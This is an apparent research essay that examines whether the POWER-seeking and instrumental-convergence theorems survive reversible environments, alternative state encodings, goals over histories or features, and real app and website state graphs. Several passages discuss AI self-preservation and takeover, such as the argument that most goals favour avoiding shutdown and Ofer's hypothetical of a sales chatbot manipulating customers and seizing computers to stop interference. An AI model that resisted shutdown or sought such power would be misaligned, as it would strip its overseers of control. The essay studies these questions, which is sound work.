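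The claim about POWER is correct, except that other actions can tie with reversible ones. The one-step inequality implies that, as γ approaches 1, no action can increase the agent's POWER on average. A reversible action loses none in this limit, because the agent can return to its earlier state. Reversible actions therefore leave the agent with at least as much POWER, on average, as any other action.

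In a small graph of the kind Ofer had in mind, the agent can wait at a first state or move irreversibly to a junction that leads to four endings. With uniform rewards and γ near 1, the first state has a POWER of 5/6 and the junction 4/5. The agent should wait only if the first state has a higher reward than all four endings, which happens in a fifth of reward draws. In the other four fifths, it should leave at once, even though this lowers its POWER.

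Turner replied that he knew of such cases and that Theorem 6.13 handles them correctly, since it predicts that for most reward functions a patient agent will head for the larger set of endings. He conceded that the earlier version had a poorly worded sentence stating that actions allowing strictly more control were always instrumentally useful. The published version includes the detour example.

I think both were right, but about different things — so the useful conclusion is narrower than either position.

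 Ofer's examples count against using POWER to predict what an agent will do, and they leave the theorem about long-run states untouched.

### Ways back from everywhere

If the hub and all four endings each have an arrow back to the start, the agent can still stay in an ending indefinitely, but no ending is permanent. The agent can reach the best of the four endings from any state, so every state's POWER approaches 4/5 as γ approaches 1.

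| | No way back | Way back from L only | Ways back from every state |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER of the start | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| POWER of L | 1/2 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| POWER of the hub | 3/4 | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| POWER of A, B or C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Draws for which right is the best first move | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

At γ = 0.99, the values in the fully reversible fork still differ slightly, from 0.788 at L to 0.798 at the hub, which is one step from three of the endings. The bottom row doesn't change because three of the four endings are still on the right. The agent still goes right under most goals, but doing so no longer gives it a lasting advantage in POWER.

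Reversibility doesn't change how many reward functions favour each move, but it reduces how strongly they favour it. Suppose that the best ending on the right is worth 0.9 per step and L is worth 0.4, and that the agent goes left by mistake. If L is permanent, the agent is about 499 units of reward behind after 1,000 steps, and the loss keeps growing. If it can go back, it loses 1.4 units in total, so it has much less reason to resist when somebody pushes it to the left.

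In *Summary of the sequence*, Harris computed POWER in simulated mazes where an agent can move between neighbouring cells or stay where it is. For short-sighted agents, POWER was highest at junctions all over the maze. As Harris raised the discount rate towards 0.99, the highest values concentrated in a few cells near the centre. A footnote explains that these are relative values, and the colours in the animated map run from the lowest to the highest value in each frame, so this concentration is compatible with the levelling in the reversible fork. In one of the mazes, no cell is more than seven steps from a central junction. By the k-step bound, that junction can differ in POWER from any other cell by at most 0.07 at γ = 0.99 and 0.007 at γ = 0.999. The centre's lead therefore shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more patient.

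### Names for how much can be undone

Researchers who study learning in MDPs classify environments by which states an agent can return to. An MDP is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second with positive probability. According to *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024), Bather introduced this class in 1973, and Platzman added the slightly wider *weakly communicating* class in 1977.

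In a communicating MDP, an agent with a positive probability of reaching the target can always try again if it fails. *General agents contain world models* (2025), which assumes an environment of this class, proves that some policy eventually reaches the target with probability 1, though the time this takes may be random. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, define the diameter of an MDP as the longest expected travel time from any state to any other, using the quickest policy for each pair. In the fully reversible fork the diameter is 3, the number of steps from L to A.

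The k-step bound also works with expected travel times, because the average of $\gamma^\tau$ over a random travel time τ is at least γ raised to the average of τ. In a communicating MDP with diameter D, the POWER of any two states therefore differs by at most

$$(c-b)(1-\gamma^D),$$

which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. This holds for every distribution over reward functions with rewards between b and c, so the levelling in the fork doesn't depend on uniform rewards.

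It does depend on the agent being able to try again. Suppose the only way back from L works nine times in ten and otherwise destroys the agent, leaving it in a permanent state with zero reward. If the right-hand endings are permanent, the POWER of L near γ = 1 is 1/2 + (3/10)(0.9)², or about 0.74. This is slightly below the hub's 0.75, and moving γ closer to 1 does not close the gap.

A weakly communicating MDP has one communicating region that the agent can never leave, and it may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good whatever it does. If the agent in the fork can move freely between the hub and all four endings but can never return to the start, both first moves are irreversible. A patient agent still loses nothing by making either, because it can reach every ending afterward. An irreversible action lowers POWER in the long run only if it cuts the agent off from places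 where it might want to settle.

Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, describe communicating and weakly communicating MDPs as environments where mistakes can always be undone. In both classes, the best long-run average reward an agent can earn is the same from every state. Near γ = 1, POWER is the mean of this value over reward functions, so it cannot rank one state above another. Yu and Heidt consider irreversibility pervasive in real systems. Their examples include a robot that goes down a steep slope and can't climb back, and one that damages its components by taking a risky route.

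They call problems with such irrevocable decisions *multichain*, but the term has more than one definition. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) uses a restrictive one, under which an MDP is multichain if at least one policy can settle into any of two or more separate sets of states. The fully reversible fork fits that definition, since a single policy can stay at L if it starts at L and at A if it starts at A. *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (2026) treats multichain as the widest class, which includes every weakly communicating MDP. For POWER, the important distinction is whether an MDP is weakly communicating. The original fork and the fork with one return arrow are not.

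Many environments are partly reversible. Yu and Heidt use Bather's method to divide any finite MDP into communicating regions and transient states, based only on which transitions are possible. The agent can correct its mistakes within a region. Whether to stay there or leave through an exit is a separate, higher-level problem. Theorem 6.13 is informative about choices between regions when the agent cannot later move from one to the other.

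Thorstad gives an example in which the agent is attracted to a region it can never leave. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network in which every state is one step from every other, so the agent can undo any move it makes inside. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of every option available elsewhere, and most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad uses this to question whether the theorems identify a lasting danger, since designers could fill Dreamland with harmless activities such as counting sheep.

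### Patience and deadlines

Being able to undo an action helps an agent only if it has time left to benefit afterward. A proof in *REGAL* (2012), a paper on a learning algorithm for weakly communicating MDPs, considers an agent that has n steps left and needs τ of them to reach a better state. If the agent goes there and then acts optimally, it collects the reward available from that state over the remaining n − τ steps. The agent loses little reward to the trip when n is much larger than τ, but has no time to collect any from the better state when n is no larger than τ.

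*Temporal Concatenation for Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives a related bound. The best total rewards from two starting states differ by at most the maximum reward per step times the diameter. In the fully reversible fork, this bound is 3 units, which is negligible over 1,000 steps but is the most the agent could earn in three steps.

Slow returns make the effect larger. Let A, B and C be permanent again, and suppose an agent at L needs 100 steps to reach the best of them. With n steps left, where n is at least 100, it can spend at most a fraction x = (n − 99)/n of its time there. Its best average reward per step, averaged over reward draws, is 1/2 + (3/10)x².

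| Steps left at L | Best average reward per step |
|---|---|
| fewer than 100 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 0.79 |

With fewer than 100 steps left, the agent is as badly off as if L were permanent. It needs more than about 1,100 steps before L is better than the hub, which offers 0.75. Discounting future reward has a similar effect. With no deadline, the same 100-step return gives L a POWER of 0.54 at γ = 0.99 and 0.75 at γ = 0.999. An agent with a report due in an hour gets no help from a backup that takes a day to restore, even though the state graph includes a path back.

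Short deadlines also weaken the original tendency to go right. In the plain fork, an agent with T steps in total can spend all of them at L but only T − 1 of them in an ending on the right. Right is therefore optimal for a share of draws equal to

$$\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{T-1}{T}.$$

This is about 68 per cent for ten steps, 50 per cent for three and 38 per cent for two. A short deadline thus makes a wrong turn harder to repair and the nearest ending more attractive.

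The bound in *Temporal Concatenation for Markov Decision Processes* also requires rewards and transition probabilities to stay the same over time. The paper gives examples where one or the other changes and two starting points lead to very different total rewards, even though the diameter is small. For example, an agent may be able to return to a ticket counter within a minute but find that it has closed.

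In the comments on Harris's summary, a reader suggested that if power means having options, babies must have more of it than adults, because every decision in a finite life rules out some options. Harris agreed, and proposed an experiment in which the agent goes to an inescapable "death" state after N turns. Transitions in an MDP may depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include the number of turns left. The agent can then never return to any state except death, since being in a room with 9,998 turns left is a different state from being there with 10,000. Every move before death therefore counts as irreversible, even though an agent that leaves the room and comes straight back has lost almost nothing.

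## Does the result depend on how states are counted?

Adding a countdown to the state makes every move irreversible without changing what the agent can do. Other additions can change the share of goals that favour each move, and even reverse which move most goals favour.

Suppose that L, the left ending of the fork, comes in ten versions that differ only in a file's time stamp, and that an agent going left can choose the version. There are now thirteen endings. If their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a patient agent goes left whenever the highest reward is on the left, which happens in 10/13 of draws, compared with 1/4 when there was a single L. If the ten versions must all have the same reward, the fraction returns to 1/4.

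| Rewards of the ten versions of L | Draws for which left is best |
|---|---|
| Independent, and the agent chooses the version | 77% |
| Independent, and chance picks the version | 14% |
| Three independent rewards shared among the ten | 50% |
| One shared reward, plus an independent bonus of up to 0.01 for each version | 26% |
| One shared reward | 25% |

When chance picks the version, going left is worth the average of ten draws, which is usually close to 1/2. The best of the three endings on the right beats that average about 86 per cent of the time. With the small bonuses, the largest of the ten averages about 0.009, and the share of draws that favour left rises by the same amount. That share would not exceed 26 per cent even with a million versions. Splitting an ending therefore makes it much more attractive only if the agent can choose among the pieces and its goal gives them substantially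 different rewards.

The theorems don't separate goals that ignore the time stamp from goals that depend on it, because Turner and colleagues count every way of reassigning rewards to states. For example, a goal might give 0.4 to all ten versions of L and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to A, B and C. This goal ignores the time stamp and favours right. But in 10/13 of its reshuffled versions, the 0.9 lands on one version of L, and the agent goes left to reach that particular time stamp. By Theorem 6.13, most reward functions now favour left, even though three quarters of the goals that ignore the time stamp still favour right.

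Critics have made this objection in two ways. Ofer, the LessWrong commenter who raised the problem of reversible actions, enlarges the description of an environment, while Thorstad enlarges the environment itself.

### The unread blog

Ofer's example is a student who writes up every action on a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, different sequences of actions always lead to different states, so the state graph becomes a tree. If the student also always has the same number of actions available, every state has the same number of branches.

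Suppose the agent in the fork has six buttons. At the start, three lead left and three lead right. At the hub, two buttons lead to each of the three endings. In an ending, the buttons do nothing. These buttons leave the state graph unchanged. If we then add a log of every button pressed and stop the agent after three presses, there are 6³ = 216 possible finished logs, and 108 of them begin with a move to the left. If each finished log has its own independent reward, a patient agent goes left for exactly half of reward draws. The branches are chosen equally often because the log keeps recording presses that no longer have any effect.

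In a tree that never ends, every state has an identical tree ahead of it, so all states have equal POWER when rewards are independent and identically distributed. The theorems, however, allow only finitely many states. In the finite three-press tree, POWER falls as the presses run out, but the states that the agent chooses between at any moment still have equal POWER, so the agent can't seek POWER by choosing one over another.

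Ofer pointed out that an ordinary security camera could have the same effect as the log, and so could a state that specifies the position of every atom. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, the present positions determine the past, and different actions nearly always leave different traces. On this view, the problem gets worse as the model becomes more realistic.

Turner agreed that in the unrolled tree most goals favour no particular kind of action, unless one restricts which goals to consider. He also pointed out that the tendency persists for goals carried over from the original environment. In the six-button tree, a goal taken from the fork gives the same reward to every log that ends at A, so right is still best for three quarters of draws. Turner thought the goals people might give an agent have roughly this structure, so the tendency should still appear in practice.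 That is plausible, but it is an assumption about goals that doesn't follow from the theorems.

His second objection concerns death. A security camera stops registering an agent's choices once the agent has been destroyed, so a dead agent has only one future, while a living one has many. Ofer's log keeps recording choices even after that. In reply, Ofer imagined sealing the agent's actuators in a box where they can't affect anything outside. If the box is a small enough part of the world, the agent is effectively dead, yet it still has as many different futures as before.

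### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, an inescapable network of harmless states. Dreamland is a box of this kind that somebody actually builds. In the fork, one could replace L with a ten-state Dreamland where the agent can also stay in any state. The agent then has thirteen places to settle, ten of them in Dreamland, so the figure is again 10/13. A patient agent has a POWER of 10/11 once it enters Dreamland, compared with 3/4 at the hub.

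Dreamland can be small. In Thorstad's example, the agent chooses between shutdown and two rooms with three states each. A Dreamland of three states, again with the option of staying put, contains a copy of every option in either room. By Proposition 6.9, most reward functions then make entering Dreamland at least as good as entering either room, at every discount rate.

He presents defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. One option is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there counting sheep, but then designers have an easy remedy and the threat would not last.

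Alternatively, defenders can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them all about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this answer. But if a thousand similar states are no more attractive than one, the number of states in a region is a poor guide to how much an agent will want to go there. The original argument for shutdown avoidance relied on that number, because it started from the fact that shutdown is a single state with no way out.

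### Turner's case that the model is not subjective

Turner once believed that the theorems depended on subjective modelling decisions, but later argued that they don't. When engineers build an agent, they decide what information it receives at each step (the state encoding) and what outputs it can produce (the action encoding). If what the agent receives next depends only on what it receives now and on its latest action, then these encodings and the real environment's behaviour determine the MDP, leaving no modelling decisions to an observer.

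Turner tested this on Pac-Man by supposing that someone claims the "game over" state after a collision with the red ghost is actually 5 googolplex different states. He treats this as a factual claim about the encoding. It implies that a reward function could assign a different reward to each of those states, which is false if the agent receives the same screen every time. He adds that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

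A commenter objected that the subjectivity had only moved to the choice of interface. Pac-Man could be encoded with just three states, for starting, being caught by the ghost and surviving, and then survival would offer no more options than death. Turner answered that a forecaster may be uncertain about which architecture engineers will use, but can't choose one to suit the argument. This seems right for any system that already exists. It also settles whether the student's blog belongs in the state, which depends on whether the agent receives it. For systems that nobody has built, uncertainty about the encoding makes the forecast uncertain too. Mapping a website involves a similar decision about which screens to merge into one state.

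The reply doesn't resolve Thorstad's dilemma. Dreamland is a new environment, not a new description of an old one, so the model isn't in dispute. If an agent can distinguish the states in Dreamland, Turner's remark about Pac-Man implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

That commitment is less of a problem for him than Thorstad suggests. A designer has to deal with a particular agent, and an agent rewarded for delivering parcels gains nothing by entering Dreamland, where it can only count sheep, however many states Dreamland has. To attract that agent, Dreamland would have to offer deliveries. So Dreamland is a remedy only for agents that are rewarded more for some ways of counting sheep than for others.

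But the same example also supports the other side of the dilemma. If we can't learn anything about the parcel agent from the number of sheep-counting states, we can't learn much from the number of states outside shutdown either. Omohundro gives a better reason to expect this agent to avoid shutdown, which is that it can't deliver parcels while it is off. A state encoding determines which differences a reward function could depend on, but Thorstad's challenge is about which of them an agent's goal will depend on. That challenge overlaps with his objection about permuted values, and Turner's argument about encodings doesn't answer it.

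### An agent that only writes text

For language models, the state encoding is explicit. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes generating a response as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus every token (a word or piece of a word) so far, and each action adds the next token. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses the same states, sets the discount rate to 1 and gives a reward only when the response ends. Because the text only grows, no state occurs twice in a response and no action can be reversed. Each state also contains a complete record of the agent's actions.

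This tree differs from Ofer's only in that a special end token finishes the response. A model with two ordinary tokens, an end token and a limit of three tokens can produce 15 different finished responses. One of them ends immediately, and seven begin with each of the ordinary tokens. If every finished response has an independent reward, ending immediately is best for 1/15 of reward draws, and each ordinary token is the best first move for 7/15. The counting argument therefore yields a tendency to keep writing, but not to write anything in particular.

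With 50,000 ordinary tokens in the vocabulary, all but about one in 50,000 of the possible responses run to the length limit, so under nearly all of these unstructured goals the model would keep writing until it reached that limit. In practice, language models routinely finish their answers earlier. Their training rewards depend on what a response says, rather than being drawn independently for each possible text.

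The two papers also assign the reward differently. *Hista and Numca* assigns it to the finished text, so each finished text is a terminal state with its own reward, as the theorems require. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* assigns it to producing the end token, which leads to an absorbing state with no reward. Both versions describe the same training problem, but counting endings would require converting the second into the first.

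Ofer and Turner argued about an agent of this sort, a sales chatbot. Its state is all the text it and the customer have written. Ofer asked whether this includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, the tree stays regular and POWER is constant. Turner agreed and concluded that this setting has no convergent instrumental goals.

Ofer found the conclusion hard to accept. A sufficiently capable chatbot might write a message that manipulates the customer, takes over computers and prevents anybody from interfering with its plans. In his example, the agent's messages appear in the world without any computer there running the agent, and the state records the position of every atom. Turner replied that the tree is still the same as for an agent putting one string after another into a row of slots. Nothing that happens in the world can change which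 strings the agent may write, so it can't gain or lose power in the theorems' sense. Swapping rewards between branches shows that as many goals favour one message as another.

Ofer then clarified that the goal he had in mind for the agent was to maximize the total amount that the customer pays. The best sequence of messages for that goal might well include a takeover. Turner pointed out that this is one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is about most reward functions. Ofer answered that nobody will build an agent by drawing its goal uniformly from all possible reward functions, and that simple goals deserve more weight.

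Turner and Ofer were each right about their own question. Turner's symmetry argument is valid for the count over all goals. It gives no reassurance about the chatbot Ofer described, because the count gives that chatbot's goal no more weight than any of the countless goals that reward gibberish. This particular argument for power-seeking fails in a regular tree, but that doesn't show that an agent in the tree will be harmless.

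A deployed language-model agent falls between the two cases. Its transcript contains its own commands and the replies of programs and people, and it never returns to an earlier state. If an operator ends the process, the transcript stops growing, so the branch that leads to shutdown is shorter than the others. The tree is then no longer regular, and most unstructured goals favour avoiding shutdown. Turner likewise said that POWER is no longer equal across the chatbot's states once the model includes the possibility of switching the chatbot off.

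### Goals over histories

Turner later extended the theorems from rewards for states to goals that depend on the agent's whole history. His example is an agent that sees a small black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees.

With four pixels and three steps, only one sequence of images is possible after the fatal first move of flipping the first pixel. If the agent flips the second pixel instead, it has four choices at each of the two remaining steps, which gives 16 sequences. A goal over observation histories assigns a value to each complete sequence of images. Because there are 16 of these sequences for the one fatal sequence, at least 16/17 of the reshuffled versions of any such goal favour flipping the second pixel over the first. Over 50 steps, the ratio of sequences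 is 4⁴⁹ to 1, or about 3 × 10²⁹ to 1.

A goal over action-observation histories also distinguishes between the moves that an agent makes after it dies. After the fatal flip, the agent can still make 16 sequences of button presses, and each sequence is a separate history with its own value. Each first move therefore leads to 16 histories, so the tendency disappears. Turner concluded that in a deterministic environment, optimal behaviour for most of these goals would look like random twitching.

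| What the goal can depend on | Possibilities after the fatal flip | Possibilities after flipping pixel 2 | Versions that favour pixel 2 over pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of images | 1 | 16 | at least 16/17 |
| Sequence of images and actions | 16 | 16 | half |
| Final state only | 1 | 7 | at least 7/8 |
| Whether the agent is alive | 1 | 1 | half |

The third row corresponds to ordinary reward functions for a patient agent, whose average reward depends only on the state where it ends up. Different sequences of flips often produce the same final image, so there are fewer final states than histories, and the gap widens quickly. After 50 steps, the living agent still has only eight possible final images, because each step flips exactly one pixel, which puts half of the sixteen images out of reach. The bound for states is then 8/9, while the bound for observation histories is almost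 exactly 1. Turner inferred that an agent with a random goal over observation histories might be far more dangerous than one with a random reward function.

A language model's transcript includes its own tokens, so a goal over transcripts is a goal over action-observation histories. This explains why the text-only agent had no preference among ordinary tokens. It doesn't mean that engineers could make an agent safer by adding its past actions to its input. A reader raised this with Turner, observing that many goals over action-observation histories ignore the actions. Those goals favour survival as strongly as before, but they are a tiny share of the enlarged set, and the rest of the set is evenly divided. If an agent is rewarded for deliveries, adding a log of its actions to its input enlarges the set of goals it might have had but does not change its actual goal.

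### Goals over features

Real objectives usually depend on a few features of the world, such as points scored or parcels delivered, rather than assigning an independent value to each state or history. Turner therefore considered rewards that are weighted sums of features and shuffled only the weights.

In one of his small grids, an agent that goes left can settle on a triangle or a blank square, and an agent that goes right can settle on a circle, a star or a blank square. If we count states, the left options fit into the right options only once, so the theorems guarantee that at least half of the versions of a reward function favour right. If the reward depends only on the shape under the agent, there are three weights to shuffle, two of them for shapes on the right, so at least two thirds of the versions favour right or are indifferent.

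Defining reward over features can also remove the guarantee. In another grid, the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates. Going left leads to squares with coordinates (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). An agent with two negative weights goes left, and still does if the weights are swapped. Swapping the coordinates doesn't turn the left squares into part of the right side, so the theorem doesn't show which side most goals favour.

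Turner applied the same reasoning to the strategy game StarCraft II, with a reward equal to a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end. If any weight is positive, he expected training to produce an agent that gathers that resource and stays alive to do so. If all the weights are negative, he expected the agent to learn to get rid of its resources and then be indifferent to losing. A commenter replied that in a version with large initial stocks, even an agent rewarded for ending with nothing might first cripple its opponent, so that nobody could interfere with its spending. Turner agreed that some games would work that way, but he didn't think the standard game would.

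His general condition is that whenever a goal that designers might plausibly specify favours the smaller set of options, the swap used in the proof must turn it into another plausible goal. In the fork with ten versions of L, exchanging A with a single version produces a goal that depends on a time stamp. If such goals are implausible, the proof that most goals favour left fails. Exchanging A with all ten versions at once produces a goal that still ignores the time stamp, which restores the original tendency to go right.

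This is also the best available answer to the second half of Thorstad's dilemma. Counting can still be useful when agents value similar states similarly, but it has to count the differences that matter to plausible goals. A thousand ways of counting sheep then add up to one option. The same rule applies to the other side of the comparison, where it can weaken the case for shutdown avoidance. If goals don't distinguish A, B and C, left is best for half of draws instead of a quarter. Turner noted that a reward that depends only on whether the agent is alive gives an even split, even where counting states would give a ratio of 1,000 to 1. So his earlier suggestion that survival wins overwhelmingly because there are trillions of things to do while alive holds only if goals distinguish among a great many of those things.

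Tarsney avoids part of the difficulty by counting final outcomes instead of the points along the way, so a log changes nothing unless it is part of the outcome. But someone still has to decide which outcomes count as different. Survival ranks above destruction because a surviving agent could get the same lottery as a destroyed one by doing nothing, so the lotteries available to it include those left after destruction. If an idle machine and a destroyed one count as different outcomes, doing nothing no longer gives the same lottery, and the ranking by inclusion doesn't apply. Splitting outcomes can break the inclusion in this way but merging them can't, so the case for survival is safest when outcomes are described coarsely.

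The same question arises for a newer theorem about badly specified goals. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a lower bound on the information about a designer's preferences that a reward function must contain for a highly capable agent to pursue it safely. The bound is proportional to 1/p, where p is the highest chance that such an agent could bring about any one outcome on purpose, averaged over the environments it might face. The paper's first theorem assumes that the rewards for different outcomes are independent. In its example of a coding agent, an outcome is the entire stream of future prompts, data and logs, so p is tiny and 1/p might be in the millions or billions.

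Their second theorem groups outcomes into cells and assigns each cell one reward, so p becomes the chance of reaching a cell. They argue that 1/p would stay just as large, assuming that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. That assumption is doubtful when the outcomes in a cell differ only in trivial details of a log. If every cell holds a million outcomes, each attainable with an independent chance of one in a million, the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cell with probability 0.63, and 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6.

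## What do operating systems and websites look like as state graphs?

Researchers who test software agents have begun to draw state graphs of real programs, mostly to find out where an agent went wrong. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang et al., 2026) maps ten phone apps, including TikTok and the navigation app Amap, for a benchmark called GraceBench. Together the maps contain 2,909 distinct screens and 3,116 observed transitions. Only 374 screens, or 13 per cent, have two or more recorded actions to choose from.

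These graphs have barely more than one arrow per screen, largely because of how the team made them. An agent would seldom have a choice to make if those were the only arrows.

### Mapping a phone app

An AI agent explored each app on an Android phone. After every action, the software waited two seconds, then saved a screenshot and a list of the controls on screen. The agent named the screen and chose what to try next, and a separate program carried out the action and recorded the result. The agent explored the app's main functions first, such as search, product pages and the cart in a shopping app, and the settings menus later. The team then merged screens that differed only in details such as changing content, but kept different tabs, dialogs and scroll positions separate.

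The program could list up to 60 possible taps per screen, so the agent left many of them untried. It never confirmed a payment, order, login, permission change or public post. Zhang and colleagues also dropped 83 observations whose destination they could not match to a known screen, and they don't claim to have covered every function.

These maps are missing some transitions. The map of Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, has 827 screens and 763 transitions. Connecting 827 screens takes at least 826 transitions, so the map must consist of at least 64 disconnected pieces, even though the explorer reached every screen. Across the ten apps, at least 167 screens have no recorded exit. (The 374 branching screens account for at least 748 transitions, which leaves at most 2,368 for the other 2,535 screens, each of which has at most one.) In the theorems, screens without exits would be terminal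 states, but on a phone the user can usually press Back.

The benchmark's test runs give better evidence about whether models can get back after a wrong turn. Eleven models attempted 169 tasks under two sets of instructions, for a total of 3,718 runs. After straying from the routes that led to the goal, they returned between 56 and 86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. A successful return took between 1.4 and 2.3 steps on average. About half of the successful runs included a wrong turn or a loop. Runs stopped after 15 actions, so a model that failed to return may have run out of actions before finding the way back.

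An agent can therefore usually recover from a wrong turn in these apps. If it can get back in two steps with certainty, the k-step bound limits the loss of POWER from the wrong turn to 0.02 at γ = 0.99, for rewards between 0 and 1.

### One state for a billion pages

A shop the size of Amazon sells billions of items, so a graph with a state for each item's page would be too large to plan with. *ActionEngine* (Zhong, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) solves this by treating all pages with the same layout as one state. For example, two forums with different posts become a single "forum page". An operation can also take an input, so one arrow labelled "go to the kth post" represents the links to all the posts on the page.

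They tested the method on WebArena, a set of working imitation websites for evaluating agents.

| Site | States | Operations | Operations per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion forum | 57 | 130 | 2.3 |
| Online shop, customer's side | 59 | 105 | 1.8 |
| Online shop, administrator's side | 184 | 1,182 | 6.4 |
| GitLab, for hosting code | 219 | 1,148 | 5.2 |

These small maps are good enough for planning. After some repairs to the maps, an agent that usually planned a whole task in advance completed 91 per cent of 655 tasks. Claude Code, a coding agent that chose its actions one at a time, completed 83 per cent with the same underlying model.

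But merging removes the differences between items, and goals often depend on those differences. Someone who wants a particular printer cares which product page they reach. So the merged map is a poor basis for counting endings, whichever side one takes in the dispute over counting states.

The map also hides changes to stored data. When a shop administrator saves an edited product description, they may stay on the same editing page. The map shows this as an arrow from a state to itself, the same as for reading the page, even though customers will now see the new description.

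Old settings can disappear from the map in the same way. In one task, Claude Code had to add favourable reviews to a product's description. It opened the product, left to read the reviews, and returned to the product list, but couldn't find the product again because an earlier search filter was still applied. The merged map showed this list as a state Claude Code had already visited, even though the filter made it a different state.

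*AutoWebWorld* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps such information by defining a state as a page together with a set of variables, including the search query, filters, form contents and cart items. Each action has preconditions (a customer may have to choose a size before adding a shirt to the cart), and some variables carry over from one page to the next. These states are closer to those of an MDP than page layouts are, because whether a checkout button works may depend on what is in the cart.

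Including these variables in the state makes the graph much larger. Ten independent on-off filters turn one page into 1,024 states, and a cart that may or may not contain each of 20 products multiplies that number by about a million. Wu and colleagues could list the variables because they generated their 29 websites themselves. On a real site, only the screens are visible. After a click on "add to cart", the display may change without showing whether the site has stored the right quantity or discount.

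The theorems hold the states fixed and vary the goal, so they can't be applied to a map whose states depend on the goal. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds such a map by merging screens that play the same role in the agent's current task, however different they look. This helps with diagnosing failures.

### Views, data and permissions

It helps to separate three kinds of change that these maps mix together.

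| What changes | On a website | In an operating system |
|---|---|---|
| The view | Opening a page, scrolling, switching tabs | Changing folder, opening a window |
| Stored data | Editing a profile, filling a cart | Writing to a file, installing a program |
| Permissions | Logging in, revoking a colleague's access | Becoming administrator, changing who may read a file |

Moving between views is nearly always reversible, because looking at a page or folder seldom alters it. Designers also provide ways back, and many sites have a menu on every page that links to the main sections. Zhong and colleagues found such links so common that they had to exclude them before their software could divide a site into meaningful clusters. Exceptions to reversibility include a link that works only once and a half-completed form that vanishes when the user leaves.

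Changes to stored data vary more in how easily they can be reversed. An agent that can edit a profile can usually edit it back, while deletions, payments and messages are harder to reverse. Permissions determine which moves exist in the other two layers. For example, an agent can't open a folder without the right to read it, or change its contents without the right to write there.

### The address bar

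In a browser, opening a page by its address is even quicker than using a menu. WebArena's agents have a command that opens any address, so they can reach any public page whose address they know in one step. In an operating system, a command with a folder's full path also reaches that folder in one step.

This comes close to a condition in one of the results of Turner and colleagues. Their Proposition 5.4 puts a ceiling on POWER:

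$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) \le \mathbb{E}_R\Big[\max_{s'} R(s')\Big].$$

A state has the maximum possible POWER if the agent can go from it to any state in one step with certainty and stay there indefinitely, because no agent can do better on average than to occupy the most rewarding state all the time. An agent with an address bar can open any public page and leave it open. If there are n such pages, with independent rewards uniform between 0 and 1, each page has a POWER of n/(n+1) at every discount rate, so every page keeps the agent's options equally open.

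Real browsing only approximates this. Servers fail, and some pages appear only after the user submits a form. An agent also has to find an address before typing it, a difficulty the optimal agent in the theorems doesn't have.

An agent that could only follow links would often be unable to get from one web page to another. Broder and colleagues (2000), in *Graph Structure in the Web*, analysed more than 200 million pages and found that a path of links from one randomly chosen page to another existed only about a quarter of the time. They described the web's shape as a bow tie. A little over a quarter of the pages formed a central core, where links led from any page to any other. One wing held pages that led into the core but couldn't be reached from it, and the other held pages that could be reached from the core but didn't lead back. Meusel and colleagues (2014), in *Graph Structure in the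 Web – Revisited*, found about half of a much larger collection of pages in the core, but cautioned that the sizes of the other parts depend heavily on how the crawler gathers pages.

If an agent can only follow links, many moves on the web are irreversible, and the choice of page can make a lasting difference to POWER. Being able to type a URL into the address bar removes nearly all of that difference for public pages.

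### Where the options differ

That leaves the places an agent can't open with an address alone. Suppose there are 1,000 public pages and another 1,000 behind a login, and that one agent has the password while another can't get it. If every page has an independent uniform reward, POWER is 0.9995 for the agent with the password and 0.9990 for the other. The gap is tiny because the best of 1,000 public pages already has close to the maximum reward. If instead only one page has any reward, and it is equally likely to be any of the 2,000, the agent with the password has a POWER of 1 and the other has 1/2.

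The second case is closer to office work, where a task such as correcting a product's price can't be done equally well on another page. Administrator rights also let a user perform more operations, as well as see more pages. In the maps by Zhong and colleagues, the administrator's side of an online shop has about three times as many states as the customer's side and eleven times as many operations. The two sides are separate test sites, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

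Permissions can also create one-way moves. An administrator can often give up administrator rights with a single command, but an ordinary user can't restore them with another. Several wrong passwords may lock an account that only someone else can unlock.

Money and computing quotas have similar effects, since they limit what an agent can buy and which programs it can run. If the agent has no income, spending permanently lowers its balance. A monthly quota renews automatically, though perhaps only after the agent's deadline. So large differences in options should arise mainly where an agent gains or loses credentials, rights, money or computing time, and seldom where it opens another page.

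### Measuring an agent's influence

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, offer a partial test of this argument. Empowerment is a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions influence what happens later. They use a version that depends on how the agent actually behaves:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[\,I(a_t;\, s_* \mid s_t)\,\big].$$

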